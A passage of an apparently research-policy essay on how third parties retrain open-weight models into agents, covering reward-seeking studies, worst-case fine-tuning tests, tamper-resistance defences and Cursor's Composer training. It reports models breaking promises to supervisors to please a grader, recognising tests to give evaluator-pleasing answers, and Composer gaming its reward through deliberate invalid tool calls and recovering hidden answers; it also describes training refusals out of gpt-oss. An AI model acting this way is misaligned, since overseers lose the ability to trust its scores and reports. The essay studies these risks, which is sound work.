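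This is evidence against the claim that more outcome reward always means more instrumental behaviour. It is weak evidence about agents, because the prompts asked for text and the model had no tools or lasting stake in the outcome. Two AI judges agreed on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% near the peak. The researchers also capped every response at 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often lengthens a model's reasoning, so later checkpoints may have looked better partly because the cap cut them off before they reached a decision.

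Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a change in the other direction. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints from the reinforcement learning that made OpenAI's o3 more capable, before any safety training. They wanted to know whether the model aimed to do what its developers intended or what its grader would reward, and had to separate the two because they usually coincide.

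The researchers made two copies of each checkpoint. They gave one copy invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They gave the other copy documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows how much more beliefs about the grader affect it than beliefs about the leadership.

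| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On 14 coding tests, the grader's influence on the model also tended to grow during training. The model's preferences between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little, so it had not just become more suggestible. When the team applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the released model and 86 points in versions that others had trained to cheat.

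This is the best evidence so far that outcome training changes a model's goals as well as its abilities. But aiming for a high score is different from seeking money or resisting shutdown, and the o3 result comes from a frontier developer's long training run, not a small one by a third party. The gpt-oss result is closer to third-party training, but those versions had learned to cheat on purpose.

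The results also suggest a problem with questionnaires such as the one Alparslan and colleagues used. Some of the models that Højmark and colleagues studied recognised a test and chose the user's preference because they predicted that an evaluator would reward that choice. A fall in stated power-seeking could therefore mean that a model has fewer such aims or that it is better at predicting what evaluators like to see. Alparslan and colleagues accept that their results cannot establish a model's internal goals.

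The behaviour of Yudelson and Ivanov's agents gives some evidence that they lacked a strong drive for reward. In one unfamiliar environment, a model could raise its score by obtaining more processors than it was supposed to have. GPT-OSS cheated more in that environment as its training progressed, but mainly by doing the calculations before the timer started. In other environments, the trained models often tried one trick and gave up, even when a little exploration would have revealed an easy way to win. An agent with a strong drive for reward would have tried harder. The trained models also showed no change on a test of their stated goals.

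None of these experiments tests the case at the centre of the debate. To do so, researchers would need to take a checkpoint without agent training, train it with outcome reward on tasks with hundreds of tool calls, and test the finished agent in settings where it can really acquire resources or avoid being switched off. They would also need to train a second copy on the same tasks by imitation, to separate the effect of the reward from that of greater ability. Olmo 3 would be a reasonable model to start with, since its developers have released its training data and checkpoints from before any reinforcement learning.

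## Developers' worst-case fine-tuning tests before releasing weights

A developer can't recall weights after publishing them. To find out beforehand what others could turn its model into, the developer can train the model as a hostile user would, test the result, and then decide whether to publish the original. The usual safety test, which measures how often a model refuses dangerous requests, covers only the version the developer plans to release. Anyone who downloads that version can train it to stop refusing or to get better at something dangerous.

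### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the best-documented test of this kind in August 2025. It had delayed the release of its open model gpt-oss that July for extra safety testing, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *can open weight models ever be safe*. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) continued the reinforcement learning of a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, using the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

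The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model to answer questions using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it gave the model a command line, a browser and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a hidden string. The team blocked web pages that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

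OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below the "High" risk level in its safety rules. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also compared the biology results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see what gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

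| Test | Trained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |
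| Four outside biology tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated computer networks, no hints | Both solved none | Not compared |

Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused and the trained one rarely chose to browse. The trained model's small improvement on the professional challenges was within the margin of error. The team also tried training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts and having it choose among several possible next actions, but neither method added more than four points. The team estimated by extrapolation that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could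 make that many attempts in private on a copy of some software, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and published the weights. The team had not given the other open models the same training, so their scores probably understate what an attacker could get from them. This supports OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss added little, but it does not show how dangerous the available models already were. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each slightly ahead of the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like a large step. They also say that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might do better.

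### Long tasks and changed goals

OpenAI's safety rules also cover a third risk, AI that speeds up AI research. This risk is the closest of the three to general agency, and OpenAI did not train gpt-oss to maximise it. OpenAI tested the released model and the version without refusals on software and research tasks, and found both well below the High level. It expected further training to add little, because the main reinforcement learning for gpt-oss had already included many such tasks.

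That argument is reasonable for gpt-oss, and in the Tmax experiments, too, the strongest starting model gained almost nothing from more agent training. But it fails for a model whose developer has kept to a training-objective limit, because that model would not already have had such training. It could improve greatly with it, as the 72-billion-parameter model in the Nebius experiment did. A developer that followed OpenAI in skipping this part of the test would miss the ability that the limit was meant to withhold.

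The cybersecurity results provide a little evidence about long tasks. Most of the failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools, and giving up too early on promising approaches, rather than from anything specific to security. Zhu and colleagues found that multi-turn training can teach a model to keep going after a mistake, but OpenAI's 264 challenges may have been too few and too narrow to teach this.

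The team also didn't report whether the training had changed the model's goals. A release test could check for one such change by running Højmark and colleagues' test of reward-seeking before and after training. They have already used that test on gpt-oss-120b.

### What a test for agency would need

An equivalent test would measure how long a task the model can complete after a capable third party has trained it. The training budget should match what the best-funded likely third party would spend over the years that people use the weights. OpenAI's seven-figure sum is a sensible minimum for a large model, although the cost of a realistic attempt depends heavily on how long the practice tasks are.

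The test would also need far more environments than OpenAI used for cybersecurity. The Nebius and Tmax teams each used thousands of practice tasks to cover a single kind of work. Before starting reinforcement learning, the developer should train its model to imitate some public recordings of other agents, since a third party can do the same. OpenAI's attempt at imitation achieved little, but gpt-oss had already been trained as an agent. A model without that training would probably benefit more, as Qwen3-8B did.

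**Task lengths** should run from minutes to days, so that the developer can report a length and not just a score on a fixed set. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model has an even chance of completing. According to a participant in the online discussion *how far behind are open models*, METR put Kimi K2 at 58 minutes by this measure, but at 15 minutes for an 80% chance. A developer should therefore choose the success rate in advance. Measuring the model before and after training gives R and T, two of the three quantities in the formula for the surviving share of a limit. If the developer uses its best methods, the result after training is also a fair estimate of the third, D, the length its own agent would have reached.

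The hardest part is deciding when to stop training. The gpt-oss team used scores on a separate set of challenges to decide when to stop cybersecurity training. If a model is new to agent work, a flat score could mean it has reached its limit or has not yet succeeded often enough to learn. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a trainer who samples 256 attempts per step, as the Tmax team did, would see a success about every 39 steps, and the score could stay flat for a long time before rising. The developer should treat a flat score as a limit only after demonstrations and easier tasks have produced regular successes. It should also decide before testing what result would stop the release or move it to a more restricted tier, like those Özcan and colleagues propose.

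A developer that has promised not to train agents with outcome reward on long tasks would have to break that promise to run such a test and learn what others could do with its model. A limit on this kind of training would therefore need an exemption for testing, with rules on who may run the trained model and when to delete it. The exemption should at least require developers to keep the weights private, as OpenAI did with its maliciously trained versions.

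A cheaper but less complete approach is to offer the model through a fine-tuning service first and see how far customers get in training it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* recommends this as a stage before release. The company, which publishes open models and sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker, points out that the provider can monitor customers and revoke their access. But this test depends on customers wanting to train long-task agents, and dangerous customers may wait for the weights.

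### Which developers have published a test

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the technical reports for the most downloaded language-model family released in 2025 by each of ten developers. Only OpenAI reported testing its model after harmful retraining. The other nine reports, including those on Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5, mentioned no such test, though the developers may have run tests without publishing them.

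Little had changed by spring 2026. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They proposed four standards for evaluating open models and found that one family met all four and most met none.

Thinking Machines published a fine-tuning test in July 2026, when it released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, and the smaller Inkling-Small. It trained versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. These versions offered no more help than existing open models. The company describes training the models to stop refusing, but not training them to become more capable in those fields, so its test was narrower than OpenAI's.

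To look for signs that Inkling might escape human control, Thinking Machines tested it for agentic ability, strategic deception and sabotage, as described in the *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The evaluation company Apollo Research also tested the model for scheming. Thinking Machines describes versions without refusals only in connection with weapons and cybersecurity. A worst-case fine-tuning test for agency would also run the control tests on a retrained version. Inkling was already a strong agent, scoring 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, so results from it, like those from gpt-oss, reveal little about a model whose developer limited its agentic training.

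*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, calls worst-case tests under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before any open release. The UK AI Security Institute also favours such tests, with full access to the model for auditors. The framework describes Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 as an example of good practice. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.ai widened access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework's account of this release does not mention a fine-tuning test.

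The framework leaves loss of control out of its list of risks because its developers see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes that risk worse. I think this reasoning is weak, because hardly anyone has looked for the evidence, and a test the framework already requires for other dangers would supply it.

Developers learn little from removing refusals in a model that already complies with harmful requests. Forkast reports that Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI published on July 27, 2026, had helped develop exploits "without pushback" in an evaluation. A worst-case test of such a model has to try to increase its abilities.

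### Making weights resist retraining

A limit on training objectives might survive release if developers could publish weights that others could not retrain for a given purpose. One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data. Casper and colleagues report that models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning on knowledge related to biological weapons. But OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data for gpt-oss, and the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

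Filtering works best on knowledge that a model gets from particular documents. Agency probably depends more on general skills, such as planning and noticing errors, which a model can learn from ordinary code and prose. Filtering also doesn't prevent an agent from looking up information while it works.

Other methods alter a model after it has learned the unwanted material. Most of them simulate an attacker's supervised training and adjust the weights so that real training of that kind goes slowly or ruins the model. Researchers often report that their own defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best last for several hundred training steps when other teams attack them. The defences that do hold tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues cite attacks in which fine-tuning on as few as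 ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for erasing knowledge. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also addresses this weakness.

A defence that withstands several hundred fine-tuning steps gives little protection against agent training. Together AI's run lasted 200 steps and the Tmax runs 500, so a third party could wear down such a defence in an ordinary run, although steps of different kinds are not strictly comparable. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. None of the ten language-model developers they examined reported using tamper-resistant training.

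### Why reinforcement learning gets past these defences

Supervised training pulls a model towards fixed answers, so a defender can predict fairly well how the model will change. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the trainer only scores them, which makes the changes much harder to simulate. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing defences against harmful reinforcement learning, and the protection was gone within 50 steps. The attack also did less damage to the model's other abilities than harmful supervised training did. Supervised training at a common learning rate cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics from 89.4% to 33.2%, while reinforcement learning left it at 89.2%.

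Their own defence exploits the fact that a group of attempts with equal scores teaches a model nothing. Feng and colleagues train the model to give nearly the same safe reply every time it receives a harmful request. They measure the variety in its replies by entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token, and they prove that

size of the update ≤ C × √H,

where H is now the average entropy of the model's replies and C is a constant. A model that hesitates equally between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. If it becomes 99.9% sure of one of them, its entropy drops to 0.008, and the largest possible update shrinks to about a ninth. The defence also scrambles the probabilities of the unlikely tokens, so an attacker who does push the model away from its safe reply tends to get gibberish.

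Feng and colleagues used four kinds of reinforcement learning to attack three protected models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Afterwards, the models gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the test questions, compared with 43% to 86% for unprotected models. Protection persisted through 500 steps of one attack, but when the attacker trained on requests unlike those used to build the defence, the rate of harmful answers rose to about 14%. The team also tested a 14-billion-parameter model. The published attacks concern answers to questions, not agents with tools, and the assumed attacker lacks the resources for a full round of post-training.

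Even a perfect version of this defence would not stop third parties from training a released model to act as an agent. Feng and colleagues designed it to allow harmless training, and a protected model learned mathematics through reinforcement learning about as well as an unprotected one. A third party can train a long-task agent on bug reports and spreadsheets, which look like any other legitimate use. To block that training, the developer would have to suppress variety in the model's responses to ordinary work, which would make the weights much less useful to everyone else.

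Developers could instead use a method better suited to the problem: confine a chosen ability to separate modules during the original training, then leave those modules out of the release. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this only at small scale. If the ability is agency, a developer would also have to use the same kind of worst-case test to show that a third party could not train a replacement module.

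## Agents that companies have built on other developers' open weights

Several companies have trained other developers' open models into agents and then sold or published the results. In each case, the company chose the model, the training and usually the tests, and nobody trained a second copy with one stage left out for comparison. But these cases involve much larger models and budgets than the controlled experiments.

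### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor sells a coding tool in which an agent reads and edits a customer's files, runs commands and searches the web. In March 2026 it released its own model for this agent, Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the company chose among Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Cursor tested each model's knowledge of programming libraries, how well it kept track of a file through many edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's private code. It ignored agent benchmarks because reinforcement learning can change a model's agentic ability so much that earlier scores don't reliably predict the final result. Kimi K2.5 did best on knowledge and DeepSeek V3.2 did best on the other two tests. Cursor picked Kimi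 K2.5 because it performed strongly overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems.

Training had two phases. In the first, continued pretraining, the model was trained again to predict the next token, on a large dataset of mostly code. Federico Cassano, the research lead, said in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that this phase was almost at the scale of pretraining. Cursor had tested this phase on a smaller Qwen model by giving three copies different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better later earned higher rewards.

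The second phase was reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. Cursor's method updates all the model's parameters and, like Dr. GRPO, skips the division by the standard deviation. The model trained on each task only once, and the tasks became harder during training. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, how concise it was, and whether it followed good engineering practice. Cassano declined to give the interviewer more detail.

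Cursor worked to make the sessions realistic. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine with a full development environment, including a browser. A private copy of Cursor's production servers supplied the tools, so they behaved much as they do for customers. Each of its clusters could manage hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second. Cursor didn't buy practice environments from vendors. Cassano said GitHub already offers a very large number, since a model can install whatever software a public project needs to run.

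One cluster did all the training, while Fireworks AI ran the model's attempts on other clusters in the United States and Europe. The training cluster sent the others only the compressed changes to the weights, because sending the full trillion-parameter model after every step would have been slow. Each step changed the weights so little that the compressed changes came to a few gigabytes. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the run used four clusters in all, and that Cursor also used chips that served its previous model, Composer 1.5, at hours when few customers were using it.

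To stop the model from overworking easy requests, Cursor subtracted a penalty for effort:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x is a weighted count of the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, and so do the 21 units from 99 to 120. The agent therefore has a strong reason to be quick on a small job but little reason to cut a long one short. By contrast, the customers in OpenAI's beta mostly ended up with agents that took fewer steps.

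### One reward for a chain of contexts

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Composer 2's context window holds 200,000 tokens, and a long coding job can produce far more than that. Many harnesses either drop the oldest text or ask a model to summarise the work so far, and both methods can lose something important.

Cassano and Rush, in *Training Composer for longer horizons*, describe how Cursor made the summaries part of the training:

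1. The model works on the task until the text reaches a set length.
2. The harness asks it to summarise.
3. The model thinks about what matters and writes a summary, on average about 1,000 tokens long.
4. It continues in a fresh context that contains the summary, its plan and the remaining tasks.

On hard tasks the model repeats this loop several times. The training software scores the final result once and applies that score to every token the model wrote in every context, including the summaries. If an attempt fills three contexts and has an advantage of +0.75, the first search in the first context receives +0.75, even though its text was dropped after that context.

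This is a clear case of long-horizon outcome credit, because a summary does nothing for the customer by itself and the model can learn to write a good one only from the success of later work. Under MONA, a myopic training method from Google DeepMind, an overseer would have to judge the summary without knowing whether it had helped.

Cassano and Rush compared trained self-summaries with a carefully written summarising prompt that was thousands of tokens long. At both context lengths they tested, 80,000 and 40,000 tokens, the trained summaries halved the errors that summarising caused and used a fifth as many tokens. An early version of Composer 2 worked for 170 turns on a Terminal-Bench task to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor, and solved it. At one point it condensed more than 100,000 tokens into about 1,000, listing what it had built, which errors it had fixed, what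 was still broken and what to try next.

According to Cassano, training attempts ran to millions of tokens. A training-objective limit that counted the tokens or actions in one context would miss most of such an attempt, so a rule would have to count across the whole chain of contexts. A limit in hours might also miss it, because an agent works much faster than a person. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks told Sequoia Capital that a simulated session might take five to ten minutes, or longer for longer tasks. The same job might take a programmer hours.

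### How much Composer 2 improved on Kimi K2.5

Cursor ran Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 in the same harness on three benchmarks. CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor engineers' coding sessions, and SWE-bench Multilingual extends SWE-bench beyond Python. Moonshot had also published scores for Kimi K2.5 on the two public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, Cursor's harness | Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's figure | Composer 2 | Gain in Cursor's harness | Gain over Moonshot's figure |
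|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 | 25.3 | None |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 | 10.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 8.6 | 0.7 |

Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 is smaller when measured against Moonshot's figures. It shrinks by about a quarter on Terminal-Bench and almost disappears on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Cursor itself describes the two models as similar. Composer 2 was trained in Cursor's harness and Kimi K2.5 was not, so some of the gain came from learning to use Cursor's tools. Someone who wanted an agent for the kind of bug fixing in SWE-bench Multilingual could have got nearly the same result by running Kimi K2.5 in a harness that suited it, without further training.

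Outside models don't always score lower in Cursor's harness. GLM-5 scored 6.4 points below its developer's figure on SWE-bench Multilingual but 3.4 points above it on Terminal-Bench. I think 11 points is the better estimate of what Cursor's training added on Terminal-Bench, because that figure comes from testing each model in a harness its developer chose.

CursorBench is the closest of the three to long, realistic work. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public SWE-bench tests, and the median request is 390 characters. In one task, the agent must work out from a brief complaint how often a display bug occurs in 954 recorded chat responses. But CursorBench also favours Composer 2 the most, because Cursor wrote it from the kind of session the model had trained on. Composer 2 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.4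 (63.9).

These gains come from both phases together, so they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. During the second phase, however, Cursor found that the model's average score and its best-of-K score, which counts the best of K attempts at each task, both rose. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems and not just repeating the ones it knew.

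In the interview, Cassano came closer to the opposite view, saying that continued pretraining widens the range of things the model might do and reinforcement learning then sharpens that range. Cassano suggested that early reinforcement learning mostly teaches the model to act like an expert instead of a student, and that further improvement takes much more computing. A rise in best-of-K at a small K is compatible with both accounts, because the starting checkpoints in Yue and colleagues' experiments overtook the trained models only after tens or hundreds of attempts. The rise does count against the idea that a long commercial run must narrow what a model can do.

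### Tricks the model learned

Cursor watched for unwanted habits during training and added rewards to discourage them. Composer 2 began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and using the command line for everything instead of its other tools. Cursor also penalized the model for leaving items unfinished on to-do lists it had written.

Cursor also trains Composer on its customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that collects billions of tokens from live sessions, turns customers' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. In a trial with Composer 1.5, customers kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

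Cursor's Composer model learned two ways to avoid bad scores during training. At first, Cursor threw out any example that contained an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, which kept the failure from counting. Later it learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. If Cursor hadn't changed the reward, the model would have edited less and less.

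Jackson and colleagues argue that real customers make cheating easier to notice, because a customer with a job to do will complain, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Their argument is plausible for cheating that annoys customers, but less reassuring about cheating that pleases them and harms someone else.

Cassano also told Sequoia Capital in an interview that the model can sometimes distinguish simulated sessions from real ones, and that it then tries tricks to raise its reward. He gave no figures, but his remark fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that some models recognise a test and choose what they expect an evaluator to reward. If Cassano is right, a company can't safely assume that its agent will behave with customers as it does in simulation.

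All these habits are examples of goal misspecification. They aren't evidence that Composer acquired aims outside its coding tasks, which is the change that proponents of a limit on training objectives fear most. Cursor caught the habits because it had a product to protect and staff watching the training. A third party without a product or such staff could easily release an agent that still had these habits.

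### Composer 2.5

Cursor released the next version, Composer 2.5, in May 2026. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company trained it from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as the previous version, using 25 times as many synthetic tasks. To make one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program while keeping the rest running. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the program's original tests provide the reward.

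Cursor also tried to fix a weakness of outcome reward, which is that one mistake in an attempt with hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final score. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. The reward for the whole attempt still applies.

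The larger supply of tasks led to more inventive cheating. In one case, the model found a leftover file from a program that checks Python code, worked out its format and recovered the definition of a function it was supposed to rewrite. In another, it reconstructed an outside company's programming interface by decompiling Java files. Cursor used other AI agents to monitor the training and find these cases.

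*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, reported independent results on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's harness, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 65 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, both at high reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 averaged $0.44 per task in its fast mode, while Opus averaged $4.14. Both rival models ran in their own developers' harnesses, so this comparison is fairer than one on CursorBench. The results show that a company building on another developer's open weights could come within a few points of the leading closed agents of the time, at least in coding.

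### How much of the work was Cursor's

On March 20, 2026, Lee Robinson of Cursor posted that only about a quarter of the computing used to train Composer 2 had gone into Moonshot's base model, according to Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency. By that estimate, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot. Cursor scaled up its training from the same checkpoint for Composer 2.5, so Cursor's share of the computing was probably larger for that model.

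Robinson's figure is hard to reconcile with the premise that a third party can add agency for far less than the original training cost. But Cursor was trying to match the best agents in the world, and its share includes continued pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. Someone content with a weaker agent could stop much earlier. The figure does show that a third party can do most of the training, and then the distinction between the original developer and the company that "fine-tunes" its model means little.

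In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and called its use of Kimi K2.5 an example of the open-model ecosystem Moonshot wants to support. Moonshot added that Cursor had used the model through Fireworks' hosted training platform, under an authorised commercial partnership. Fireworks could therefore have refused the job, but Cursor could have trained the model elsewhere because Moonshot had published the weights.

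Cursor doesn't plan to depend on open models for long. Cassano said that learning to pretrain a model first would have long delayed a useful product, so Cursor began with the last stages of training and worked backwards. SpaceX has since bought the company. According to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*, Cursor was training its next model from scratch with ten to twenty times as much computing as its earlier ones. Open weights let Cursor start building models before it could pretrain one, and a developer that publishes a model without agent training could likewise help a future competitor that never adopted the limit.

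### Ultramarine and rewards for office work

Reinforcement learning works well for coding partly because a program can test the result. In October 2026 Paper Instruments, which develops AI for office work, published an agent built by training Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash on tasks with no such check. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes synthetic tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations, such as writing a memo on a company that a client may buy.

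Each task has a list of criteria, and a judge marks each one as met or unmet. The reward combines these marks, with more weight on the criteria that matter most professionally. For example, if three criteria had weights of 3, 2 and 1, a memo that met the first and third would get 4 of the 6 possible points.

Most of the difficulty is in writing the criteria. In the company's example, a note to a board must distinguish a new financial forecast, which the board can approve now, from the external wording, which lawyers must clear first. A criterion that required a particular phrase from a model answer would reject good notes that put it differently. If the criterion were only "a useful forecast update", notes that left out the lawyers would pass. The company's criterion describes the distinction the note must make without prescribing a phrase for it.

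Unlike Cursor, Paper Instruments decided against training on real users' sessions. A user who asks about the ten largest medical technology companies may mean the largest by revenue without saying so, and a reward based on that session would penalise an agent that reasonably ranked them by market value.

Ultramarine scored higher than its starting model, GLM-5.3 Flash, on all six office-work benchmarks that Paper Instruments used, by 4.1 points on average, and wrote 6.5% fewer tokens. On the company's own test suite, it came within three points of Claude Opus 5.5 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $6.96 for Opus. Most of Ultramarine's ability probably came from Z.ai, since the improvement over the starting model is small and the comparison with Opus depends on tests that Paper Instruments wrote. Ultramarine is still some evidence that third parties can use outcome reward where success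 is a matter of judgment.

### INTELLECT-3 and an earlier starting point

Prime Intellect, a company that builds open tools for training AI, started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base for the model described in *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025). GLM-4.5-Air-Base is the version that Z.ai released without its own instruction and reinforcement training. It has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time.

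The team first trained the model to imitate about six million worked examples in mathematics, code, science, tool use and conversation. A second, smaller round focused on agent work, with recordings of bug fixing and of models using tools. Many of the examples came from DeepSeek-R1, so the new model learned some of its skills from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning followed, with 256 tasks per step and 16 attempts at each task. Each step took about 25 minutes. The tasks included mathematics, programming, logic puzzles, web research and software repairs. The agent could take up to 200 turns on a repair, and its reward then depended on the project's tests. A web-research attempt earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The work, including trial runs, took two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips.

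Because Z.ai had trained the same base model itself, the two results can be compared directly.

| Benchmark | Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 82.0 | 88.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 61.5 | 69.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 73.9 | 81.9 |

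On all six tests, an outside company got better results from the base model than its developer had. The numerator in the formula for the surviving share of a limit is the developer's result minus the third party's, so it would be negative here. Withholding the later stages of training would have preserved none of the limit on these tests. But none of the six is an agent benchmark, and a model can do well on all of them by answering questions one at a time. They therefore don't show whether practice on software repairs made INTELLECT-3 a better or worse agent than GLM-4.5-Air. Senghaas and colleagues found that rewards were still rising when they stopped training, and they planned to continue with more agent tasks.

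### Starting checkpoints that were already agents

The companies in these cases mostly improved models that already worked as agents. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), presents the model as agentic and describes its reinforcement learning. According to Moonshot's product site, Kimi, the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents through as many as 1,500 tool calls. Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its "base model", but it probably didn't start from a model trained only to predict text. Cursor describes its starting point as an open-source checkpoint, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry found public weights for the finished model but none for an earlier version.

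Ultramarine's starting point was GLM-5.3 Flash. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's report on an earlier model in the same series, describes three rounds of reinforcement learning, one of them for agents. GLM-5.3 Flash probably had similar training.

| Product | Starting checkpoint | Agent training it already had | What the company added | Gain on agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | Reinforcement learning, including work with sub-agents | Continued pretraining and reinforcement learning | 10.9 to 14.4 points on Terminal-Bench |
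| Ultramarine 1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash | Probably reinforcement learning for agents | Reinforcement learning with written criteria | 4.1 points on average |
| INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base | No reinforcement learning, but possibly agent data | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | No comparison |

Even INTELLECT-3's starting checkpoint may have had some agent training, because some developers now begin that training before the point at which they would publish a base model. GLM-5's mid-training data included long records of agents' work. *TrajLong* (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), turns records like these into mid-training exercises, such as combining evidence from different parts of a long job or tracking how a situation has changed. It reports broad improvements across twelve agent benchmarks. A developer that wanted to hold back agent training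 would have to check its mid-training data as well as its rewards.

None of these companies has therefore shown what happens when a company builds an agent on a strong model whose developer deliberately left out agent training. When Cursor chose its model, it ignored agent scores because it expected reinforcement learning to change them. It then put the model through a long phase of text prediction, which may have weakened some of the agent habits Moonshot had taught it. A company that works this way might well be willing to start from a model with no agent training. But all three of Cursor's candidates were already capable agents, so Cursor did not find out how much harder that would be.

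## What third-party agent training costs in compute, environments and skill

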